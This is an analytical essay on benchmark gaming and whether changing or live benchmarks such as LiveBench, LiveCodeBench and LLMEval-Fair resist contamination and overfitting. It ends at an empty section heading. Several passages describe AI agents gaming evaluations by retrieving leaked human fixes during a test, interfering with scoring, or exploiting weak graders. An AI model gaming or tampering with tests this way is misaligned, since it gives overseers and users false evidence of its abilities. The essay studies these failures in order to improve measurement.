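# Do changing and open-ended AI tests resist benchmark gaming?

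## What benchmark gaming is and what a changing test is meant to prevent

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models, consisting of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run their models on the same tasks and publish the scores, which buyers, researchers and journalists use to compare models. Most popular benchmarks are fixed, meaning that the questions stay the same after publication. Other benchmark makers build changing tests (often called "dynamic" or "live" benchmarks in papers), in which they keep replacing the questions, the opponents, the judges or the events that a model has to predict. They do this largely because developers can raise a model's score on a fixed test without improving the model.

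*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and broke each into a task, a metric and a "phenomenon". In GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the task is to answer word problems briefly, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe the phenomenon directly, so a score is evidence about it only to the extent that the task is a good stand-in. This property is called construct validity, and only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered evidence that their benchmark had it.

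Benchmark gaming means raising a test score, intentionally or not, without raising the ability the test is meant to measure. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses the term only for strategic actions, which is too narrow because a developer who trains on a copy of the public web can include a test's answers by accident, and the score is then just as wrong.

### Why developers want high scores

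Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls benchmarks the rulers of AI "in both senses of the word" because they both measure models and steer the field. In 2012 a neural network's clear win on ImageNet, an image-classification test, set off the deep learning boom.

Companies also use benchmark scores to sell their products. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes scores as a fixture of launch posts and sales decks, and cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores were a routine input to choosing a model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, which makes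 it hard to compare developers. The researchers conclude that the choice of tests serves market positioning more than measurement.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents a small economic model in which a firm can spend on genuine quality, on optimising for the benchmark, or on influencing which benchmarks count. The return on influence grows with the stakes attached to the scores. The model is theoretical and is not backed by measurements of actual spending. Distrust of benchmarks alone does not seem to remove the reward for gaming them. The computer scientists in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) knew that fixed tests invite gaming but still used leaderboards as "weak priors".

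A fixed public test need not fail. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test questions locked away. They put them on the internet instead and tuned their models against them for years, yet the method worked. ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade. Researchers later built ImageNot, a noisy dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, and trained the main models of the period on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although their absolute scores did not carry over. Hardt concludes that the value of benchmarks lies in ranking models.

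In this account, the training data changed. ImageNet-era models all learned from the same training set. Language models learn from huge scrapes of the web, and nobody outside the developer knows how much test-like material went in. A worse model may therefore score higher because it trained on more of that material. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material just before the test. This adjusts how a fixed test is given and requires no new questions, so changing tests may not be the only way to make benchmarks reliable.

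### How SWE-bench Verified decayed

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a programming test. Each task comes from a problem that was reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's programmers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken.

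Many SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of them. They rejected 68.3%, and OpenAI released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved 33.2% of those 500. In the announcement, OpenAI also warned that static datasets are "inherently limited" and that the internet text used to train models probably already included the tasks.

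Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped using the test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) OpenAI asked whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. Engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model could not solve reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the test's 500 tasks. In one task the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. With that many faulty tasks, a flawless programmer with no inside knowledge would have scored at most around 84%, not far above the leading models.

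But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the report did not mention, and the model's written reasoning identified the approximate software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, over up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact task wording for some tasks. Gemini did this when given only a task's identification number.

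The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a name that a model could not guess, models that have seen the name before have an advantage, so the rankings near the top of SWE-bench Verified partly reflected how much of the benchmark each model had already seen. The size of this effect is unclear, because OpenAI published examples of recall but no count of the tasks each model remembered. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* also points out that OpenAI may gain from declaring a test contaminated when its rivals do well on it. According to *SWE-bench*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a model estimate how likely each fix was to have been memorised, and argued that memorisation does not explain Mythos Preview's gains.

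OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test built in much the same way. Scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data, or material it can look up during the test, includes test questions or answers. A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models and their scores are near the highest seen on it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks. They require both conditions for saturation. They call it stagnation when the best models cluster at a low score, in which case a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

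Saturation, when every leading model scores close to the maximum, can be good news. If the test is valid, the models have most likely mastered the task, and it makes sense to retire the test. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether the models have mastered the task, the test is contaminated, or it is too small or noisy to detect the remaining differences between models.

### Five routes to an undeserved score

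There are at least five kinds of benchmark gaming, and a defence against one may do nothing to prevent the others. SWE-bench Verified is mostly known for one kind.

The simplest form of benchmark gaming is knowing the test items. The model has already seen the question, the answer or a close copy, and recalls the answer instead of working it out. OpenAI found this when it questioned the three models.

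A developer can also train a model on the type of task in a test without using any of the test questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a common assumption that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench tasks. If so, scores would rise on both old and new tasks of that type, while other programming work would improve less or not at all. This pattern, task-type overfitting, is harder to identify than memorisation because practice sometimes does teach the skill being tested.

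Developers can raise a reported score without any special training by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, a practice known as best-of-N selection. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The best score will on average be about three points above the versions' true level. *Benchmarking Is Broken*, a position paper, names selective reporting by developers, along with contamination, as a source of hype.

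Another way to game a benchmark is to please or corrupt the judge, which may be a program, another model, or people who vote. Each has weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit. Reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro found that the main fault in 9.4% of its tasks was tests that check too little, which an unfinished fix can pass. Hardt notes that models acting as judges favour their own answers. Where people vote, someone can submit fraudulent votes.

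An agent tampers with a test when, during the test, it finds a leaked answer or interferes with the scoring instead of doing the task. In the notes to its own runs of *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI says it cuts off network access and deletes the later history of each project's code, because that history contains the human fix. The leaked fix is a form of contamination, and an agent that retrieves it during the test is tampering.

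### The case for tests that change

Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) make the strongest version of the argument in *Static Benchmarks Are Broken*. They point out that high scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, drop sharply when someone reorders the options, rewords the question or adds a distracting detail. Such changes should not affect the scores of a model that understood the material. They blame the use of fixed question sets when models train on the whole web, and they want programs to write new questions at the moment of testing. No model can have seen a question that did not exist yet, so this removes "instance-level contamination by construction". They grant that changing tests also have weaknesses, but argue that these are tractable, while the weaknesses of fixed tests are structural.

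*RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions when they should, gives the idea a mathematical form. In simplified terms,

observed score = true success rate + shift from contamination + sampling noise.

Making a test four times as long halves the noise in its scores, but if the test is contaminated, the scores stay shifted by the same amount. Using freshly generated questions removes the shift.

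This seems right, but the "true success rate" in the formula is only the rate on questions from one generator, which in RefusalBench applies 176 functions that alter a text. A developer with access to the generator can produce as many practice questions as it wants. The phrase "instance-level" limits the claim to knowing the items, so it doesn't cover the other four routes to gaming.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) goes further and calls for tests that can "continually pose fresh, unsolved challenges", so that models never exhaust them. Some designers replace the list of questions with an open-ended environment, a setting with no top score, such as a game against opponents who keep improving. Akhtar and colleagues use "open-ended" differently, for benchmarks where the model writes its answer freely instead of choosing from a list of options. GSM8K is open-ended in their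 sense but has a fixed list of questions, while chess against ever-better players has no top score even though the choice of moves is limited. When Akhtar and colleagues report that the open-ended format did not protect tests from saturation, they are therefore referring to freely written answers, not open-ended environments.

Optimists about changing tests make two claims: that scores keep reflecting models' ability, and that the test keeps distinguishing between models. Either can be true without the other. If a program generates new sums every morning, memorising old answers won't help, but the test can't rank models that all add correctly. Scores on a leaked exam may differ widely because some models learned more of the leaked material than others. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) found no standard criteria for judging changing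 tests, so it helps to state what would settle each claim.

The obvious check for memorization is to compare a model's scores on questions written before and after its training data ends. A sudden drop at that date suggests memorization, but the newer questions may just be harder. If memorization is the cause, the drop should come later for models with later training data. Passing this check is evidence only against memorization. To detect overfitting to a type of task, evaluators can check whether gains carry over to different work that needs the same ability, and whether the ranking holds when all models get equal practice, as in Hardt's method. Other kinds of gaming would show up in records of how many versions a developer submitted, in voting logs, and in transcripts of what agents did.

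A changing test can tell the leading models apart only if the gaps between their scores exceed the noise after each renewal. If the results are treated as independent, two models scoring around 80% on 500 questions need to differ by roughly five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing models over time takes extra work because, as Baack and colleagues note, someone has to run the old models again on the new questions. Otherwise, a lower score could mean a weaker model or harder questions that month. If the leaders' scores are again close together near the top soon after every renewal, that is evidence against the claim, unless the models have mastered the task. Broken questions can also produce wide gaps, as `get_annotation` did for any model that had never seen the name, so a wide gap isn't always a good sign.

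## Replacing the questions on a schedule

Several changing tests use material published after a model's training cutoff, the date on which its developer stopped collecting training data. The tests' maintainers collect and filter this material, turn it into questions with checkable answers, score the models, and drop the questions after they have been public for a few months.

### From new text to retired question

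LiveBench, a general test for language models launched in June 2024, goes through the whole cycle of replacing its questions. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 tasks in six categories, from mathematics to instruction following. In one of the simplest, a program inserts common misspellings into the abstract of a recent research paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. The original abstract is the answer key, so the maintainers don't need a person or a model to grade the answers. In other tasks, the model puts the shuffled sentences of a new film's plot summary back in order, or converts a recently published data table from one file format to another.

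The maintainers filter questions partly by difficulty, loosely aiming for ones on which the top models succeed 30% to 70% of the time. A program marks each answer between 0 and 1, then averages the marks within tasks, within categories and across categories. Each month the maintainers replace about a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest tasks and those that are currently easiest for models, so the whole test turns over in roughly six months. They also keep each new batch private for a month, so about a sixth of the questions behind the leaderboard are private at any time.

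The first two updates were smaller than this rule suggests. The first added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132. LiveBench has since grown. *Position* (2026), a paper on how much evidence a claimed record needs, used LiveBench leaderboard results for 58 models in seven categories.

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, keeps old problems in each new release and labels every problem with the date of the contest it came from. Testers can then use only the problems newer than a model's cutoff. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, the sixth release was still the latest public one on 10 July 2026. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live apply the same idea to repairing real software. Their maintainers turn recently reported and recently fixed problems from public projects into tasks in the SWE-bench format.

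Uncheatable Eval has no questions at all. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collect newly published fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code, and measure how well a model predicts each text. A language model reads a text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, a compression program using the model's predictions would need one bit to store it. At a probability of 1/1,024 it would need ten. Adding up these costs gives the length of the compressed text in bits:

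B = −Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens).

The score is the compression rate, which is the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. It is calculated as 100 × B / (8 × number of bytes), where B is the compressed size in bits. A 100-byte sentence takes up 800 bits, so a model that compresses it to 48 bits scores 6%.

In the July 2026 edition, Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on 7,000 samples, 500 from each of 14 categories. Among the 25 models in their main comparison, Gemma-4-31B had the best (lowest) average, 6.00%, followed by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base at 6.24%. The method suits base models, which have finished general training on text but have not yet learned to follow instructions. It cannot assess the skills that later training adds, which are much of what people use in a chatbot or an agent.

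It may also be a poor way to tell very large models apart. Across the 80 models, the compression rate follows the curve 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328, where P is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 6.5% at 30 billion parameters and 5.9% at 300 billion, so a tenfold increase in size would lower the rate by about 0.6 percentage points, if the curve holds that far beyond the models tested.

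### Drawing from a hidden bank

Maintainers can also prepare far more questions than they need and give each model a different sample, rather than wait for new material. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws its questions from a bank of more than 220,000, taken from Chinese university exams and coursework. Each model gets 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten academic disciplines. The system sends them one at a time and never reuses a question for models from the same institution.

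The last rule matters because developers host most leading models on their own servers. Testing such a model means sending the questions to its developer, who could keep them and train on them. The developer would gain little by doing so, because two random draws of 1,000 questions from a bank of 220,000 share only four or five on average, even without a rule against repeats. The bank is less varied than its size suggests, though, because annotators approved 78,009 original questions and a language model produced the rest as variants, for example by turning a multiple-choice question with four options into four fill-in questions. A developer who kept one exam might therefore see some related questions in the next, but still only around ten in a thousand.

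This protection has now ended because Zhang and colleagues have published the full bank so that others can reproduce their work, and a developer can train on all of it. The newest results on the LLMEval project's leaderboard date from December 2025. The team says it will keep adding questions to the bank, which would restore some of the protection for as long as the new questions stay unpublished.

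Scores on the bank also levelled off near 90, a problem that secrecy could not solve. Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro led with 93.67, and the next five models all scored between 90.3 and 91.3, too close together to rank reliably using separate draws of 1,000 questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau to fundamental limits of current model architectures, but wrong answer keys or errors by GPT-4o, which marks the answers, could also produce one. Whatever the cause, the leading models have nearly mastered the bank, and drawing new questions from it does not make the test harder.

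### Do scores fall at the cutoff?

The best-known evidence that changing tests resist gaming is now old. White and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Roberts and colleagues of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Models did far worse on problems published after their training cutoffs. On problems from before the cutoff, they did better the more often a problem appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. A general rise in difficulty would explain the drop but not the link with GitHub. That link could have another cause, though, since popular problems may also be easier.

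Another test from 2024 used new questions written in the style of an existing benchmark. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that model families such as Mistral were up to 13% less accurate on a private mirror of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, than on the original. The comparison is a good one because both sets require the same kind of work. However, the models in these studies are long out of date, and the effect may since have grown or shrunk.

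Newer attempts have reported bigger numbers, but on weaker evidence. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, a 2026 conference paper by Liang, Yu and colleagues, introduced ArxivRoll, which generates a private test from recent research papers every six months. The researchers use each test once, then publish it and mark it as expired. In one task, the model is given the sentences of a passage in the wrong order and picks the right order from four options. To measure how much public tests overstate a model's ability, the researchers compare its public score p with its private score c in the same field, using 2(p − c)/(p + c). A public score of 70% and a private score of 30% give 0.8. The full measure adds a similar term for tests without a counterpart. It was 1.41 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.48 for Llama3.1-70B, and the researchers read high values as a sign of overestimation on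 public tests.

That reading is hard to accept because some models scored below chance. Guessing among four options gets about 25% right, yet on the reordering task in computer science, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 20.5% and Phi4-Reasoning scored 2.0%. Memorising public tests cannot push a model's score on a private test below chance. The experimenters allowed at most 50 tokens per answer and accepted only exact matches, so a model that writes out its reasoning before answering would reach the limit and score zero. The measure probably reflects trouble with the answer format as well as memorisation, and it also includes any difference in difficulty between a school maths test and a scrambled research paper.

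Zhang and colleagues looked for memorisation more directly. They blanked out parts of 1,000 questions and gave models three attempts to fill them in, on the hidden bank and on two public exams, C-Eval and AGIEval.

| Model | Hidden bank | C-Eval | AGIEval (Chinese) | AGIEval (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 179 | 224 | 248 | 179 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 136 | 153 | 97 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 76 | 117 | 105 | 66 |
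| o3-mini | 75 | 45 | 74 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 62 | 86 | 54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 72 | 77 | 55 |

Most models completed more of the public questions than the hidden ones, which is consistent with the public questions having leaked. But o3-mini completed more of the hidden questions than of any public set, and Claude Sonnet 4 did equally well on the hidden bank and the English exam. Models can evidently guess some of the blanks, or some hidden questions had leaked too. The largest lead for a public set over the hidden bank was 73 questions in 1,000.

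The researchers also argue that leakage distorts rankings. C-Eval ranks Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro two places higher than LLMEval-Fair does, and they say these two models have the highest completion rates. But by their own counts, DeepSeek-V3 completed more C-Eval questions than Doubao, and C-Eval ranks it two places lower than LLMEval-Fair does. The comparison also covers only six models, and the two rankings disagree on four of the 15 possible pairs.

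The value of refreshing a test depends heavily on whether contamination changes the order of models. Hardt defended fixed tests on the grounds that rankings can remain reliable when absolute scores do not. Tan and colleagues, who have good reason to stress the danger of contamination, cite a 2026 paper by Xiao and Cheng titled *Contamination inflates scores but rarely reorders large language model leaderboards*. If that holds generally, refreshing corrects scores more than rankings. It could still affect the order near the top, where a point or two decides which model comes first.

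Comparing models with different cutoffs would give firmer evidence, but it requires many problems. Suppose model A scores 60% on problems from before its cutoff and 45% on later ones. Model B, whose training data cover both periods, falls from 62% to 58%. B's drop suggests that the later problems are about four points harder, so memorisation may explain the other 11 points of A's drop. With 100 problems in each period, and the two models disagreeing on about a quarter of them, the margin of error on those 11 points is about 14 points. With 400 problems in each period, it shrinks to about 7. Many monthly batches are so small that they can reveal only gross memorisation in a single model.

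LiveBench keeps about a sixth of its questions private, but this check has the same limitation. With about 167 private questions and 833 public ones, it would reveal memorisation in a model scoring around 65% only if memorisation had raised the model's public score by roughly eight points. The maintainers also tend to replace whole tasks, which makes scores on old and new questions hard to compare. In the second update, all the new questions were mathematical, so a model that did worse on them might have been worse at mathematics.

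### What a publication date does not guarantee

A question's recent date protects it only until someone trains a model on it. Five sixths of LiveBench's questions are public at any time, and a developer training a model this month can include them in the training data. In the extreme case, a model that would otherwise score 60% would score 93% if it had memorised every public question. Nobody has shown anything close to this, but the protection still depends on developers either training more slowly than the maintainers replace questions or voluntarily leaving the public questions out.

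Source material can also age before a test is published. LiveBench's mathematics section drew on school competitions from the previous 11 months, with the wording and the order of the answers changed. Liang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025, on an ArxivRoll edition labelled 2024b. Those models may have been trained on the papers whose sentences they had to put in order, so they may already have seen the answers even though the questions were new.

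Newly published material can also contain older content. A news story repeats agency copy, a programmer pastes in a function from another project, and a contest setter adapts a classic problem. Tan and colleagues remove near-duplicates from their collection but warn that models may have seen copies of the same content elsewhere. LiveBench's code-completion task reuses solutions to contest problems from a public GitHub repository. Its makers cut off the last 15% to 70% of the solutions and asked models to supply the rest. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* distinguishes exact contamination, where the test item itself is in the training data, from syntactic contamination, where a reworded version is. A recent publication date rules out neither, because parts of a document can be older than the document itself.

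The cutoff is uncertain too. Tan and colleagues note that information about both publication dates and cutoffs may be incomplete. Even with perfect records, fewer questions remain clean for a newer model because its cutoff is later. In a cumulative set such as LiveCodeBench, a model whose training data run past the newest problem has no clean questions left until the maintainers publish more. SWE-rebench's maintainers disclose this problem by marking results on tasks older than the model's release.

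Dated questions also allow a form of gaming that a fixed test does not. A developer who can choose the dates can try several windows and report the best score. If a model's true level is 70% and it is tested on five separate, equally hard windows of 100 problems each, chance alone will make its best score about five points too high on average. This is best-of-N selection applied to the questions instead of the model. Maintainers can easily prevent it by fixing one window in advance and using it for every model in the comparison.

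Nor do fresh questions stop a developer from training on the type of task, or an agent from looking up answers during the test.

### Comparing models on small, shifting sets

Every replacement makes scores harder to compare. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 new questions correctly. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a score and the model's true level on questions of this kind, is

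√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points.

If a second model takes a different set of 100 questions, its score has its own error. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is 4.6 × √2, or about 6.5 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, so a gap between the models is reliable only if it exceeds about 13 points.

Giving both models the same questions narrows the margin because a hard batch then lowers both scores equally. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. If each model gets 70 right and they differ on 20 of the 100, the standard error of the difference is √(0.20 / 100), or 4.5 points, and the margin falls to about nine. If they differ on only ten, it falls to about six. Similar models tend to fail on the same questions, so the margin usually narrows most in the closest comparisons.

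ArxivRoll shows that too small a question set can make it hard to tell models apart. Liang and colleagues report errors of about one point for most open models but about seven points for commercial ones, which corresponds to roughly 40 questions per field. In computer science, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 57.1% and GPT-4o 42.9%, a gap that could easily be due to chance if the two results are treated as independent.

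Even a large set of questions doesn't help if the next edition is harder. White and colleagues report that the average score of models present in every edition of LiveBench fell by about 1.2% over the first two updates. The models had not changed, so the change in questions must account for the fall. If the whole drop came from the 222 new questions, they were roughly five points harder for the models than the rest. But the models may instead have memorised some of the removed questions, and the average score can't distinguish between these explanations.

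The same researchers found that the ranking of models barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive editions (1 means an identical order). But after the second update, 868 of the 1,000 questions were the same as before, so the order could hardly have changed much. A stronger test would rank the models on the new questions alone.

LiveBench's difficulty also changes by design. The maintainers remove questions that have become easy and aim for a success rate of 30% to 70% among the top models. If they succeed, the best score will stay in about the same range however much the models improve. The best score could be 65% in one year and 65% two years later even if the models had improved a lot in between.

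Websites that collect scores do not always keep editions separate. On 20 August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *LiveBench* table put o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, in first place with 84.6%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 80.7% and Claude Fable 5 at 78.3%. The site doesn't explain this order, but the most likely reason is that the table mixes editions. Epoch AI's *live bench* page notes that each release has a fixed set of tasks, which makes comparisons fair within a release. LLM Stats' *LiveBench 20241125* page avoids the mixing by keeping to one release, from November 2024, but this makes it a fixed test again. In June 2026 its leader was a Qwen3 model released some ten months after that edition, by which time the questions could have entered its training data.

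### Can a test that keeps changing measure progress?

Al-Lawati and colleagues object that constant updating takes a lot of work and leaves no consistent baseline for tracking progress. They would rather keep one test and publish it in a form that models can answer but not learn from. The maintainers would release the internal numbers that a reference model computes while processing a question, instead of the question's text. Another model could continue from those numbers to produce an answer, but ordinary training needs the text. This requires translating one model's internal numbers into another's without changing the question's difficulty. The proposal borrows methods for this from other kinds of transfer between models, so for now it is a research programme rather than a replacement for LiveBench.

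The objection also overstates how comparable scores on fixed tests are over time. Keeping the same questions makes scores comparable only if the questions are new to each model. SWE-bench Verified kept the same 500 tasks while models' exposure to them grew, so equal scores in different years did not mean equal ability.

Maintainers can put scores from two editions on the same scale by testing the same models on both. LiveBench's team reruns 40 to 50 models on about 200 new questions a month, or up to 10,000 answers, which they say is well within their budget. If all the old models drop by three points, the new edition is probably about three points harder, and the maintainers can adjust for it. But each adjustment has some error. If each monthly adjustment is off by one point at random, the total error after two years is about five points. The team also drops old models, keeping only about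 two versions of each model family.

LLMEval-Fair tries to solve the problem with a relative score, which divides a model's result by the best model's result on the same set of questions. This would cancel out the effect of an unusually hard draw. But the published figures divide every model's score by 93.67, the leader's result, which changes the scale without correcting for differences in difficulty. The project's leaderboard does this even for GPT-4 Turbo, which took its test in November 2023, while the leader took its own in July 2025.

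Exam boards have a more careful method. They repeat a set of anchor questions in successive editions and use item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of each question on one scale. In a simple version,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model whose ability is 0.85 above a question's difficulty has a 70% chance of answering it correctly. If the next edition is 0.5 harder on this scale, the chance falls to 59%, even though the model hasn't changed. Evaluators can detect this shift from the anchors, whose difficulty is already known, and then place old and new models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same edition.

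The method assumes that one number can measure ability. On LiveBench, instruction following correlates only weakly with the other categories, so each category may need its own scale. The anchor questions also stay in use longest, so they are the most likely to leak. A leaked anchor looks easier than it is, so evaluators would conclude that newer models had become more able when they had only seen the anchors.

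Keeping the anchors private slows this down. The LLMEval team publishes 80% of the questions in its newer logic test and holds back the other 20%, which could serve as anchors for later editions. But testing a commercial model sends those questions to its developer's servers, so even private anchors need replacing eventually. The maintainers can replace them in stages, running the old and new anchors on the same models before retiring the old ones.

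## Training on the kind of task instead of the question

Suppose a program writes arithmetic puzzles from a template: Tom has A apples, gives away B of them and buys C boxes of D apples each. How many does he have? If A runs from 20 to 99, B from 1 to 19, C from 2 to 9 and D from 2 to 12, the template yields 133,760 different puzzles. A developer trains a model on 1,000 of them, and a tester then draws 100 at random. On average, the model will have seen fewer than one of the 100. It may still answer all 100 correctly, because it has learned that the answer is always A − B + C × D. If the tester instead asks how many apples Tom started with, the model may fail.

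Training on the kind of task instead of the question is task-type overfitting, and new questions don't prevent it. Even without the tester's question-generating program, a developer can usually write a similar one from a few published examples.

Practice questions and test questions can also come from the same software. *REASONING GYM* (2025) presents a library of over 100 puzzle generators, built for training models, and argues that memorisation is no concern because no two puzzles are identical. That is true of the individual puzzles, but a developer could still train a model on the same generators that a test uses. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, make a similar argument for a pipeline that turns textbook chapters into multiple-choice questions, which testers can regenerate to limit contamination.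 A developer could run the pipeline on the same books, but the practice would have to cover several textbooks of machine learning or finance instead of one formula. The breadth of a generator therefore matters more than the number of questions it can produce.

Some evaluators have treated this kind of preparation as contamination. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) counts a model as contaminated if it was trained on material from the same distribution as the test, even if it never saw the test questions and the developer chose that training deliberately. This is because the test was meant to show what a model can do after only a few examples.

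Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, ran into this problem earlier. They had often trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels. In 2019 OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with computer-generated levels, so that researchers could test an agent on levels it had never played. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. The new levels exposed memorisation, but an agent that closed the gap had learned only one game, and its score did not measure how well it would play the other 15.

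### Do private questions or templates delay saturation?

If developers can practise for a test without seeing its questions, keeping the questions secret may not keep the test useful for long. Akhtar and colleagues looked for such safeguards in their study of 60 text benchmarks. They measured saturation with an index based on the gap between the first and fifth models on each leaderboard:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

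Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with SE and close to 0 when the gap is large. The researchers call a value of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The standard error is unusual because it uses the square root of the number of questions, n, where the ordinary formula uses n itself:

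SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

Suppose the first model scores 90% on a test and the fifth scores 86%. If the test has 400 questions, √n is 20 and SE is 0.103, so R is 0.04 / 0.103 = 0.39 and S is about 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With the same scores on 10,000 questions, SE falls to 0.046, R rises to 0.87, and S is about 0.47, which counts as moderate saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results, but this makes the index exaggerate the noise. On 10,000 questions, a gap of four points is almost nine ordinary standard errors, so the first model is better on such questions beyond reasonable doubt, yet the benchmark still counts as moderately saturated. When the researchers used n instead of its square root, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3%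 stayed in the same saturation category out of five. The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on this choice.

The index also leaves out half of the researchers' definition, the requirement that scores be near the ceiling. They take the ceiling to be the best score so far, which the leading model reaches automatically. So the index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only around 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnating.

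LiveCodeBench, the programming test with dated problems, has an index of 0.77. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that changing tests can saturate too. With the ordinary standard error, LiveCodeBench's index would drop below 0.001, because the gap between its first and fifth models is 3.9 points, or nearly three standard errors. LiveBench's index would still be about 0.70, because its gap is only 1.1 points. The finding is therefore sound for LiveBench at the time of the snapshot but doubtful for LiveCodeBench.

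Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, as the example with 400 and 10,000 questions shows.

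Private test sets gave no detectable benefit. In a conference presentation of the study, Akhtar and colleagues explain that secrecy stops helping once developers know what the questions are like, which would fit task-type overfitting well. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy protected perfectly, none of those four would have been saturated. Chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time, so a simple count could not have detected even perfect protection at the usual 5% threshold.

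The 14 templated benchmarks also did not differ significantly from the other 46. A benchmark counts as templated in the study if its questions share a sentence pattern, such as asking for the capital of one country after another. Most such tests have a fixed list of questions, so the result provides little evidence about programs that write new questions for each test.

Older tests may also saturate simply because models improve. A test written for weaker models becomes easy for stronger ones even if nobody trains models for it. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers optimise for familiar formats, but acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the cause.

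They nevertheless recommend refreshing tests, and praise designs such as Dynabench, where people write questions meant to make current models fail. This advice is qualitative. Dynabench is not among the 60 benchmarks, and they treat every benchmark as unchanging, so their data cannot show whether the top models' scores on LiveBench spread out again after an update.

### ARC-AGI: new rules in a familiar format

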